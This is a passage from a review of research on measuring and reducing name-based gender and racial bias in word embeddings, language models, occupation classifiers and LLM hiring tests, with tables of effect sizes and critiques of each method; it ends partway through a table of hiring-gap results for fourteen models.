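In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended the WEAT to whole sentences. They put the names and attribute words from 2017 into templates such as "This is Adam" and "There is love", which they wrote to add as little meaning as possible to the inserted word. They then applied the WEAT formula to one vector per sentence. They used the vector of a special marker before the first word for BERT, the vector of the last token for GPT (the predecessor of GPT-2),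 and the average of all token vectors for ELMo, another early language model.

The table shows effect sizes for five of the seven models. "GloVe average" averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence, and GenSen is a model trained to turn sentences into vectors.

| Test | GloVe average | GenSen | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.56 | 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
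| White and Black names, pleasantness | 0.52 | 0.97 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.74 | 1.63 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

All the effects for GloVe and GenSen are significant, but ELMo, GPT and BERT have significant effects only for flowers and insects. May and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the three models haven't learned the associations of names, because the test can detect an association but can't rule one out. When they used single words instead of sentences, the test didn't find even the preference for flowers over insects in the same three models. Any model of ordinary English should have that association, so the test was probably at fault.

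The templates can also weaken an effect. With GloVe, the effect size for White and Black names fell from 1.41 for single words to 0.52 for sentences, although the names' vectors were the same. "This is Katie" and "Katie is here" have different average vectors because their other words differ, and this extra variation reduces the effect size. The choice of attribute words also mattered. In ELMo, the p-value for the résumé names was 0.97 with the longer lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and 0.0001 with the shorter ones.

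May and colleagues suggest that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for models such as BERT. In GloVe, cosines reflect co-occurrence counts, but BERT's training doesn't require two sentences with related meanings to have a high cosine.

Significant associations appeared more often in tests that used names than in tests that replaced the names with terms for the groups. This may be partly because a test can use 32 names per group, while English has few common words for "African Americans".

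Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, suspected that tests on sentence vectors were missing associations. They kept the templates but used the inserted word's own vector. For White and Black names in GPT, the effect size was −1.06 with the name alone, 0.65 with the sentence vector and 1.05 with the name's own vector inside the sentence. Across six language models, the sentence vector or the word's own vector gave a significant result in 93 cases, but both did in only 35.

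Tan and Celis report that none of the negative effects were significant, but their permutation test only looks for effects in the expected direction. With 32 names per group, an effect of −1.06 is about as unlikely by chance as one of 1.06. For White and Black names in sentences, May and colleagues report an effect of 0.05 in the large version of BERT, while Tan and Celis, who built on their code, report 1.04 for the same model. The two teams' GloVe results are identical, so the difference probably comes from how they extracted vectors from BERT.

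### Asking a model to pair words

Many companies don't release their models' vectors, and they train their chatbots to avoid openly biased answers. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns the IAT into a question that anyone can ask a chatbot.

GPT-4 did well on existing tests of bias. When a question about two people gave too little information for an answer, it chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. In hypothetical yes-or-no decisions, it answered yes for 89% of White people and 91% of Black people.

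Their own test has four steps:

1. Choose a word or name for each of two groups, such as Dianne and Steve.
2. Mix two equal sets of attribute words, such as "weak" and "timid" with "strong" and "dominant".
3. Ask the model to write one of the two names after each word, and nothing else.
4. Score the answer, and average the scores over 50 runs.

The score is

bias = (stereotypical words given to A / all words given to A) + (stereotypical words given to B / all words given to B) − 1

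For example, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects equally between "girl" and "boy", and five in each group fitted the stereotype of girls in the humanities and boys in science. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A perfectly stereotypical answer scores 1, an even split scores 0, and a complete reversal scores −1.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes and report biased associations for 19 of them. The supplement by Bai and colleagues gives the scores for each test:

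| Test | Groups represented by | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, pleasantness | The words "black" and "white" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Race, pleasantness | Black and White surnames | 0.00 | −0.29 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Gender, career and family | First names such as Julia and Ben | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Gender, power | First names such as Dianne and Steve | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

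For race, the group words produced a far stronger association than the names did, the opposite of what May and colleagues had found. But "black" and "white" are also colours, and English speakers have long used them for bad and good things, so some of the score may have nothing to do with people. The surnames are also a weak test because they include Johnson and Miller, which many Black and White Americans share. We can therefore learn little from the results about first names such as Lakisha.

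The article mentions a small negative association for African names, but the average score was close to zero, at −0.03 in the main experiment and −0.11 and −0.01 with two other wordings of the question. The average can be near zero even when the models divide the words unevenly in each run. With one of these wordings, GPT-4's average for the surnames was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.22. An interval that wide for 50 runs suggests that nearly every score was close to 1 or −1. GPT-4 apparently gave the pleasant words to one surname and the unpleasant words to the other, but which group got the pleasant words varied from run to run.

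The question format probably encourages such extreme answers. Once a model has written one name after "wonderful", the obvious pattern is to write the other after "awful". A score of 1 therefore shows that a model consistently answers in one direction, but not that the underlying association is strong.

Bai and colleagues call these associations implicit, but they caution against comparing the scores with people's IAT results, because the models choose words openly and no one measures reaction times. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to newer models, using Dutch street slang instead of names. The models consistently associated the slang with people from migrant backgrounds, and larger and newer models did so more strongly. Oldenhof and colleagues point out that "implicit"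 here means that the models were asked indirectly, whereas in psychology it refers to automatic mental processes.

It is less clear why models that pass direct tests fail this one. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training that makes models look unbiased also makes them less aware of race, and so increases their indirect associations.

### Using a model's probabilities

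Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) use a model's probabilities instead of its answers in *RPAM* (Relative Probability Association Metric). The metric doesn't work with chatbots that keep these probabilities hidden.

To test the name Amy, the researchers give the model the text "These words are associated: Amy and", and record how probable each attribute word is as the next word. Suppose there are four attribute words, with these probabilities:

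| | salary | office | wedding | children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability as next word | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Share of the total | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Each share in the second row is a probability divided by the sum of all four, so the shares add up to 1. Amy's score for career over family is the average of the first two shares minus the average of the last two, or 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.20. The remaining steps are the same as in the WEAT, with these shares in place of cosine similarities.

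Using shares removes differences in the words' overall probability, which could otherwise distort the comparison. If a model assigned all four words half as much probability after a rare name as after a common one, perhaps because another name was more likely to follow, the shares would stay the same.

Hodel and colleagues ran all ten tests from 2017, including the five with first names, on GPT-2 and two versions of Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. Every effect was in the same direction as in people. The best earlier method had an F1 score of 0.82 on GPT-2, which corresponds to finding seven of the ten associations.

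The perfect result for GPT-2 is partly circular, because the researchers chose the template's wording by checking how well different versions reproduced human associations in GPT-2, using the same word lists. The Mistral results are better evidence, since the template was already fixed. But replication here only means the effect has the expected sign.

### Gender in the vector of a name

A model's vector for a name in a sentence contains thousands of numbers, which together carry information about the name, the words before it and what is likely to come next. No single number stands for gender, so An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, looked for a direction in the vector space that separates female from male.

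They started with nine pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and left out Mary and John so that no first names would influence the result. For each word, they collected 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia and added a copy of each sentence with the other word of the pair swapped in. They averaged each word's vectors over all the sentences and subtracted the midpoint of its pair. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these vectors vary most.

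The gender direction accounted for 32% to 42% of the variation in four open models of up to 8 billion parameters. With random pairs of words, the best direction accounted for about 18%. A name's score is the dot product of its vector with the gender direction, and more feminine names have higher scores.

To check the direction, An and colleagues inserted 470 first names into 240 sentences from Wikipedia and averaged each name's vectors. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a name belongs mostly to women or men. In Llama 3.1, a classifier that used only the gender score was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 75.5% for one that used the whole vector and 47% for one that used a random direction. The comparison with the whole vector somewhat favors the gender score, because a classifier trained on only 329 names can't make good use of the thousands of numbers in the vector.

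The researchers then compared three measures: the percentage of a name's bearers who are women, according to Social Security data; the gender score; and the probability of "female" when they asked the model whether someone with the name was male or female. The table shows the correlations for two of the models:

| | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of women and model's answer | 0.87 | 0.91 |
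| Percentage of women and gender score | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Gender score and model's answer | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The models' answers follow the real statistics closely, but the gender score follows them much less closely. In Mistral, it accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the percentages. The model must therefore use information about gender that this one direction does not capture.

The gender score also changes with the rest of the text. An and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?" for 28 occupations. Because these models read from left to right, only the vector for the second "Jody" can reflect the occupation. In all four models, occupations with mostly female workers moved that vector towards the female end and raised the probability of "female", while mostly male occupations did the opposite. Names used by both sexes moved most. In every model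 except OLMo, the probability changed little for names that belong almost entirely to one sex.

A careful reader would reason in a similar way. Suppose half of all people are women, and 21% of comedians are. If half of the people called Jody are women, a comedian called Jody has a 21% chance of being a woman. If 99% of the people with a given name are women, the chance only falls to 96% for a comedian with that name. So the shift is not a mistake in itself, although it will give the wrong answer for many male nurses and female comedians.

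### Guessing ethnicity from a name

In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) tested how well current models infer ethnicity from names. The main test used 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. Each sample was split equally among White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Dasanaike prompted the models with a voter's name, usually along with the county, and asked for one category.

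The usual tool for this task in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on the race of people with each surname with the racial make-up of the place where they live. The table compares its accuracy with that of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash:

| Method and information | Florida | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, surname only | 69.7% | 68.3% |
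| Gemini, full name | 82.8% | 82.3% |
| Gemini, full name and county | 83.8% | 83.5% |
| BISG, surname and county | 68.2% | 68.9% |
| BISG, full name and county | 78.0% | 78.4% |

First and middle names raised Gemini's accuracy by 13 to 14 percentage points, while the county added only about one point. Gemini's largest advantage over BISG was for Black voters. In Florida, it identified 82% of them, compared with 67% for BISG with full names.

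The balanced samples exaggerate Gemini's overall advantage. BISG uses each county's real population, so it is more likely to predict White in mostly White counties, which lowers its accuracy when only a quarter of the sample is White. If the voters were 70% White, 20% Black, 7% Hispanic and 3% Asian, the Florida success rates for each group would give Gemini an accuracy of 86.9% and BISG 85.8%.

Accuracy also varied between models. Of 35 models tested on smaller samples from four states, 30 beat the surname version of BISG in every state, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the full-name version in all four when the models used as little reasoning as possible. More reasoning could make a model much less accurate. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a balanced sample White and classified only 33% of voters correctly, compared with 73% with reasoning switched off.

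The models also recognised groups outside the United States. Gemini 3.0 Flash identified the religious sect of 66.5% of Lebanese voters in a sample divided equally among seven sects, where random guessing would be right 14% of the time. It was right for 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are distinctive, but for only 34% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other sects.

Dasanaike attributes the results to training text that places full names beside ethnic, religious and national identifiers, as when an article calls someone an Armenian composer. This would explain why first names help and why the method works in Lebanon. But Dasanaike measured the accuracy of the models' answers, not which words appear near the names in their training text, and other explanations fit the same results. A model could recognise an Armenian surname by its ending, or link a name to a group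 because the name often appears in lists with others from that group.

In Dasanaike's checks, the models remained accurate on voter files that no one had posted publicly, on voters who registered after the models' training ended, and on invented combinations of names that appear in no voter file, so they weren't simply reproducing voters' records. The result for invented combinations also suggests that a model can combine what it has learned about the parts of a name, without having been trained on the full name beside an ethnic label. One could test the explanation directly by removing the identifiers near some names from an open model's training text, retraining the model and checking whether its accuracy falls for those names.

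### Whether association scores predict behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether an association score helps predict what a program will do. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this with static embeddings in *Intrinsic bias metrics do not correlate with application bias* (2021). They altered embeddings to make them more or less biased, measured each one with WEATs, and used it to train one program to work out whom a pronoun refers to and another to detect hate speech. In most comparisons, embeddings with higher WEAT scores did not produce more biased programs.

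*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* objects that the WEATs and the programs measured different biases. For example, one WEAT concerned men, women, mathematics and art, while the pronoun task concerned doctors and secretaries. The first study had replaced the men's and women's names in the career test with general words for men and women, because the names didn't occur in the pronoun task.

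The 2024 paper repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and took the words for the WEAT from the task itself. The correlation between the WEAT score and the bias of the pronoun program was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the word lists from 2017.

This is strong evidence that matching the words matters, but the experiment changed two things at once. The researchers also used the matched words to choose which associations to strengthen or weaken in the embeddings. In the comparison with the 2017 lists, they altered associations with subjects such as mathematics and art instead. Those changes may have barely affected how the pronoun program treated doctors and secretaries, leaving little difference for any score to predict.

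Matching the words didn't help much with hate speech, where the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. For race, WEATs with the 2017 name lists had correlations of −0.17 to 0.08 with the difference in performance between tweets that resembled African American English and tweets that resembled White Americans' English. These weak correlations are not surprising, because a program can misjudge a dialect in tweets that contain no first names.

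These two studies vary the embedding while keeping the task and the program's design the same, so they test whether a lower association score makes a program less biased. Hodel and colleagues claim high predictive validity for RPAM from a different comparison, which keeps the model the same and varies the word or sentence. They calculated the pleasantness of 398 words with RPAM and asked the chat version of Mistral to rate the same words from one to five. The correlation was 0.73. RPAM's classifications of film reviews as positive or negative agreed with Mistral's with an F1 score of 0.74, where chance would give 0.5.

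RPAM can predict which words a model will rate as pleasant, but people's ratings of the same words predicted Mistral's ratings even better, with a correlation of 0.89. Much of RPAM's success may come from common knowledge about words, such as that "sunrise" is more pleasant than "vomit". The tests with words and reviews didn't measure how the model treats people with different names, and a high correlation within one model can't show which of two models treats people named Lakisha worse.

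Bai and colleagues also kept the model the same. They had GPT-4 pair words and then make a related decision, such as which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. An increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by 2.68. If the probability were 50% at a score of 0, it would be 73% at a score of 1. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so part of the relationship may come from GPT-4 staying consistent with the word pairs it had just written. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decisions are less realistic because they closely mirrored the word pairs.

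An and colleagues tested the effect of first names most directly, by changing only the name in 270 short biographies for each of 28 occupations. Llama 3.1 recognised dietitians more often when they had women's names and pastors more often when they had men's names. For each occupation, the researchers also measured how closely the names' gender scores tracked the probability of the correct occupation. Across occupations, this measure correlated with the size of the bias at 0.61 in Llama 3.1 and 0.76 in Mistral.

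The gender score therefore predicts some of the bias, but it can be badly wrong about a particular occupation. In Llama 3.1, the link between women's names and correct answers was almost as strong for nurses (0.66) as for dietitians (0.68), but the correlation between the gender score and the probability of the correct answer was only 0.12 for nurses, against 0.28 for dietitians. For accountants, the gender score falsely indicated a bias, with a correlation of −0.42, although the model recognised them about equally well with women's and men's names.

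## Removing names or their associations: the case of online biographies

A program that identifies people's occupations from their biographies may recognise dietitians more often when they have women's names. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether deleting names and pronouns would remove such differences, using 397,340 online biographies. The differences between women and men shrank but did not disappear, because the rest of a biography also contains clues to gender. Other researchers have therefore tried to change how a program learns, or the word vectors it starts from.

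### Predicting occupations from biographies

To find biographies, De-Arteaga and colleagues searched web pages collected between 2014 and 2018 for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept 28 occupations, ranging from professor, with 118,400 biographies, to rapper, with 1,406. People usually write such biographies in the third person, so the pronouns showed whether the person was a woman or a man.

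The researchers removed each biography's first sentence, which gives the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. For example, a biography that mentions patient support and diabetes might belong to a nurse. Recruiters could use such a classifier to find candidates on the web.

They tried three classifiers. One used only which words appear in the biography, one used the average of the words' fastText vectors, and one was a neural network that processed the words in order. For each occupation, they compared the share of women whose occupation the classifier predicted correctly with the same share for men.

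The word-list classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those it recognised. If a recruiter put the recognised surgeons through a second filter with the same success rates, the share of women would fall to about 9%.

Surgeons fit a general pattern in which the fewer women an occupation had, the worse the classifiers did at recognising them compared with men. The correlation between this gap in recognition and the share of women was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers.

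To test how much explicit signs of gender affected the classifiers, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the pronouns and titles, so that "she" became "he". This changed 5.5% of the word-list classifier's predictions, 4.6% of the neural network's and 12.2% of those made by the classifier that averaged word vectors. For example, a few women rappers were classified as models until their pronouns were swapped.

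### Deleting names and pronouns

De-Arteaga and colleagues then trained the classifiers again on biographies without first names, pronouns or titles such as "Mrs". Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gender gaps shrank. Romanov and colleagues, who used the same biographies with a simpler neural network, give exact figures. The typical gap fell from 17.3 to 11.1 percentage points, and the largest gap in any occupation from 51.1 to 38.5. (The typical gap here is the root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight than an ordinary average does.)

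Deletion therefore removed about a third of the gap with almost no loss in performance. But the classifiers still did worse with women in mostly male occupations and men in mostly female ones, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.74.

To check whether the remaining text still revealed gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to tell women from men. They used equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations, so the occupation itself couldn't help. A classifier using a list of words was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

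The most revealing words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". One could delete these too, but a physician may write "women" because they specialise in women's health, which is relevant to the job. The researchers considered it impractical to delete every other word that had some correlation with gender, because there were so many. They suggest that women and men may describe themselves differently or have different specialities within an occupation.

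Another of their tests shows why deleting these words from the training data isn't enough. They trained a neural network without "she", then gave it some biographies that contained the word. This network gave "she" more weight than a network trained with the word. It had never been trained on "she" in a biography, but it had been trained on other words with similar fastText vectors. First names have fastText vectors too, so the same could happen if an employer trained a program without names and then gave it résumés with names.

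### Using names to train a fairer classifier

Romanov and colleagues used names to reduce bias. Their method changes what a classifier learns from all the words in a biography, including those that remain after deletion. A classifier learns by minimising a loss, a number that is high when it gives the correct answers low probabilities. The researchers added a penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

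The penalty is high when the classifier's probability for a person's correct occupation depends on the vector for that person's name. λ sets the penalty's weight.

One of the two versions of the penalty, Cluster Constrained Loss (CluCL), first sorts the name vectors into clusters. For each occupation, it then calculates the average probability of the correct answer in each cluster and averages the squared differences between clusters. Suppose there are two clusters, one mostly of women's names and one mostly of men's. If the classifier gives "nurse" an average probability of 0.8 for nurses in the first cluster and 0.6 for nurses in the second, the penalty for that occupation is 0.2², or 0.04. The penalty would be zero if the two averages were equal.

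Covariance Constrained Loss (CoCL) doesn't need clusters. For each occupation, it calculates

c = average of (p − p̄) × (n − n̄)

where p is the probability of the correct occupation, n is the name vector, and p̄ and n̄ are their averages over everyone in the occupation. Suppose a name vector were a single number, 1 for women's names and −1 for men's. With equal numbers of women and men, the nurses in the example would give (0.1 × 1 + (−0.1) × (−1)) / 2 = 0.1. A real name vector has many entries, so c has one such covariance for each of them, and the penalty is the length of c, averaged over occupations.

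CluCL can only reduce differences between the clusters it finds. If those clusters separate names by gender but not by race, racial differences don't affect the penalty. CoCL uses the whole vector, but covariance only detects a steady rise or fall, so it would miss a classifier that did worse with both very feminine and very masculine names than with names in between.

Both penalties compare nurses only with other nurses, so the classifier has to be about as confident when it recognises female nurses as when it recognises male ones, but it doesn't have to predict equal numbers of each.

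The names are used only in the penalty during training, so the finished classifier needs only the text of the biography. An employer therefore doesn't have to record applicants' race or gender, which may be unavailable or illegal for a program to use. The classifier also doesn't have to infer whether an applicant called Alex is a woman. Training needs no group labels either, because the name vectors already contain information about gender, race and age. Romanov and colleagues used labels only to evaluate the results.

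The table shows those results for the biographies, with λ set to 2 for both penalties. The gaps are typical values in percentage points, and accuracy is the share of people recognised, averaged over occupations.

| Names and pronouns | Penalty | Accuracy | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | None | 78.8% | 17.3 | 5.1 |
| Kept | CluCL | 78.1% | 16.5 | 4.7 |
| Kept | CoCL | 77.9% | 16.9 | 4.8 |
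| Deleted | None | 78.5% | 11.1 | 4.9 |
| Deleted | CluCL | 77.8% | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| Deleted | CoCL | 77.5% | 10.8 | 4.6 |

Romanov and colleagues conclude that both penalties reduce gender and race bias with almost no loss of accuracy. This is true for most comparisons, but the reductions are small. Deleting names and pronouns reduced the gender gap by 6.2 points, while the better of the two penalties reduced it by 0.8 points. When names and pronouns had already been deleted, adding the CluCL penalty slightly increased the gap.

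For race, the penalties did a little better than deletion, which reduced the gap only from 5.1 to 4.9 points. Pronouns don't indicate race, and the classifier ignored words that appeared fewer than 20 times, so it probably never used many of the rarer names. The race figures are also less reliable, because the researchers inferred race from first and last names. When the two names suggested different groups, the researchers effectively chose one at random. Such errors mix the groups and make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

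The penalties worked much better on a second dataset, used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, race and sex. The data had no names, so Romanov and colleagues gave each person an invented one that matched their race and sex. CoCL reduced the gender gap from 29.9 to 16.3 points and the race gap from 12.0 to 8.0, while accuracy fell only from 79.5% to 79.0%. With λ at 6, the gaps fell to 4.6 and 3.8 points, but accuracy was 7.3% lower. Removing the gender gap completely would have reduced accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing.

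The income data include each person's sex directly, so training could reduce the gap by giving that feature less weight. In the biographies, the information about gender is spread over more than 11,000 words. The penalty greatly reduced the gender gap in the training biographies, to 5 points, but the gap was still 11.2 points in the test biographies without names and pronouns.

### Changing the word vectors

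A classifier built on a word embedding starts with the embedding's associations. Deleting "Amy" from a biography doesn't change the vector for "softball", which may still be close to words associated with women. To remove such associations, researchers can alter the text used to train the embedding or the vectors that result.

The method that Bolukbasi and colleagues used in 2016 alters the vectors. It uses pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a direction g that represents gender, then removes that direction from the vector w of every word that should be neutral:

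new w = w − (w · g) g

This assumes that g has length 1. Suppose each word's vector has only two numbers. The first is the word's position along the gender direction, and the second reflects other differences between the contexts of mostly female and mostly male jobs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.5, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| receptionist | (0.4, 0.7) | (0, 0.7) |
| captain | (−0.5, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

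Afterwards, all three words are neutral along the gender direction, but "nurse" and "receptionist" still point the same way, and "captain" points the opposite way. A classifier trained on these vectors could easily learn to treat the two groups of jobs differently.

This is the core of Gonen and Goldberg's criticism and explains why strongly gendered words still formed two clusters after the alteration. A word's position along the gender direction is one sign of its association with gender, and removing that sign leaves much of the association in place.

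Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, changed the training text instead. An existing method added a copy of the text with gendered words such as "he" and "she" swapped. This doubled the text and left names unchanged, so "Amy parked her car" became "Amy parked his car". Hall Maudslay and colleagues avoided the copy by giving each document a 50% chance of having its words swapped, and they swapped first names as well.

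They used American birth records to pair names that are about equally common and equally specific to one gender. A common name given almost only to girls is paired with a similarly common name given almost only to boys, and a mixed name such as Taylor is paired with a similarly mixed one. Matching by frequency avoids replacing a common name with a rare one, which could change the name's vector for reasons unrelated to gender.

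Suppose the method pairs Amy with Greg. "Amy planned her wedding" becomes "Greg planned his wedding" in about half of the documents where it appears. "Wedding" ends up near both names, but Amy still appears with "her" and Greg with "his", so the embedding can still encode which name is usually a woman's while losing much of the stereotype about what women do. The pairing ignores race, so the method isn't designed to remove the associations of names such as Lakisha with unpleasant words.

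Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared this method with others on news text and Wikipedia. Only the versions that swapped names substantially reduced the clustering that Gonen and Goldberg had found. The measure of how well the clusters matched the words' former gender associations fell by 49%. Much of the clustering remained, but the improvement supports the view that names help spread gender associations to other words. The main drawbacks are that the method requires retraining the embedding and that swapping names can make the text false, for example by changing a statement that Amy gave birth to say that Greg did.

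Swapping names in the embedding's training text doesn't change the biographies used to train the classifier. If few of the surgeons' biographies mention a husband, the classifier can still learn to treat "husband" as evidence that someone isn't a surgeon.

### Résumés written by language models

Many people now use language models to write their résumés, so a model may add clues to gender that the applicant never wrote. A study published in the journal PNAS in November 2026 tested this. Elass (2024) had registered the design in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, a May 2024 entry in the AEA RCT Registry, which is a public register of economists' experiments. In this design, the researchers tell a model that the job seeker is a woman or a man, or don't mention gender.

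The Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, describes a study in which six models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each wrote 60 résumés for each of 98 occupations, or 35,280 in total. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a classifier to tell whom each résumé was for. The classifier was right 81% of the time.

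The 81% isn't directly comparable with the 65.5% and 68.2% for the biographies, because the texts and classifiers were different. But it is more striking in one respect, because the models themselves added the differences. The researchers changed only the gender, whereas women and men who write their own biographies may have had different careers. The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties. Deleting the name from a finished résumé would not remove these descriptions.

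The models also scored the résumés. Antipov reports that women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, and higher by about the same amount where more than 80% are. Averaged over all occupations, the difference almost disappeared. In a reaction published in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), the business school professor Carlos Carrasco Farré argues that this explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. A program could pass an audit that reports only the average even if it treats women and men differently in nearly every occupation.

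A résumé's score depended on its wording and on the stated gender, so the same document could get a different score when only the gender label changed. Giving the models details of an applicant's education and experience made the résumés for women and men more alike but didn't remove the bias in scoring. Asking the models to be neutral had almost no effect. SMC España reports that asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than the original difference.

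Most of these results come from stating the gender directly, so they don't show the effect of a first name. In a separate check, the researchers used women's and men's names instead. Five of the six models still recommended lower salaries for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 showed the opposite pattern.

### Ethnic background without a name

Other parts of a résumé can reveal ethnic background too. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in total. The versions differed only in a final section on community work, activities and interests. One version of each résumé had no ethnic clues, and the others suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Earlier research had found that the languages applicants list were the main clue to ethnic background, so every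 résumé listed only English.

Chen and Xiao asked nine open models to identify the applicant's background, with "cannot determine" as an option. Overall, the models identified the intended group 75.7% of the time. Every model was always right when given the most explicit clues, but accuracy with the subtlest clues ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models.

The overall figure depends on how obvious the researchers made the clues, so it doesn't measure how often real résumés reveal someone's background. It does show that removing the name and other separate fields is not enough to hide that background when the remaining text mentions, for example, volunteering for a community association. An employer could delete the whole section, but applicants would then lose credit for anything relevant in it.

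Recognising an applicant's background hardly affected the scores the models gave. Chen and Xiao measured a difference of less than 0.13 points out of 100 between minority and Anglo applicants. When a model had to choose between two résumés, it selected minority applicants at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants. This apparent discrimination came largely from forcing the models to choose, which also made them favour whichever résumé came first. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time.

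The effect of one clue to a person's demographic group may not predict the effect of another. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different clues to the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. A program that ignores the name Lakisha might still respond to the name of a historically Black university.

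### Matching the remedy to the cause

Suppose a program scores a surgeon called Amy lower than an equally qualified surgeon called Greg. If changing only her name raises her score, the program is responding to the name, and deleting it before scoring will help. The results on the biographies suggest that a penalty during training would help less.

If her score stays low without the name, other words may be responsible. Replacing "women's volleyball" with "volleyball" would test whether "women's" is one of them. A penalty like that of Romanov and colleagues can reduce the weight the program gives to such words, but so far it has worked much better on a few facts about each person than on free text.

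The association may also have been in the classifier's word vectors before the classifier was trained on any résumés. To find out, its developers could retrain it with vectors from text in which the names had been swapped. If the gap shrinks, changing the embedding is worthwhile. If it doesn't, the cause more likely lies in the résumés or past decisions used to train the classifier.

Finally, a language model may have written Amy's résumé in less favourable terms than Greg's. Changing the scoring program would not fix the résumé's wording, but the applicant can leave gender out of her request and give the model detailed facts about her experience.

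An employer who pays to use someone else's language model usually can't retrain it or change its vectors. The employer's remaining options are to delete information from the input and test the results for each occupation separately.

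## Changing the name in hiring decisions and chatbot conversations

Researchers have often swapped the names on job applications to test how language models judge them, and the results conflict. Some models favour White-associated names, more favour Black-associated names, and one carefully planned test found no reliable difference.

### Fourteen models as hiring managers

Researchers now often compare models' results with those of a larger and more recent field experiment than Bertrand and Mullainathan's. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. The 20% of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

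*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested language models in the employers' role. The researchers chose about 6,000 entry-level job postings from similar companies and made up four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same gender, age, education and work history, and differed only in their first and last names, which came from the two field experiments. Each model read one application at a time and was asked whether the applicant should get a phone interview, answering "yes" or "no".

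A pair affects the gap only if the model invites one applicant and not the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the 14 models, invited only the applicant with the White-associated name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black-associated name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The researchers measured gender gaps the same way, using 48,048 pairs. In the table, positive gaps favour White-associated names or men's names, and asterisks mark gaps with a p-value below 0.05.

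| Model | Release | Applicants invited | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12* | 1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
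| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37* | −0.03 |
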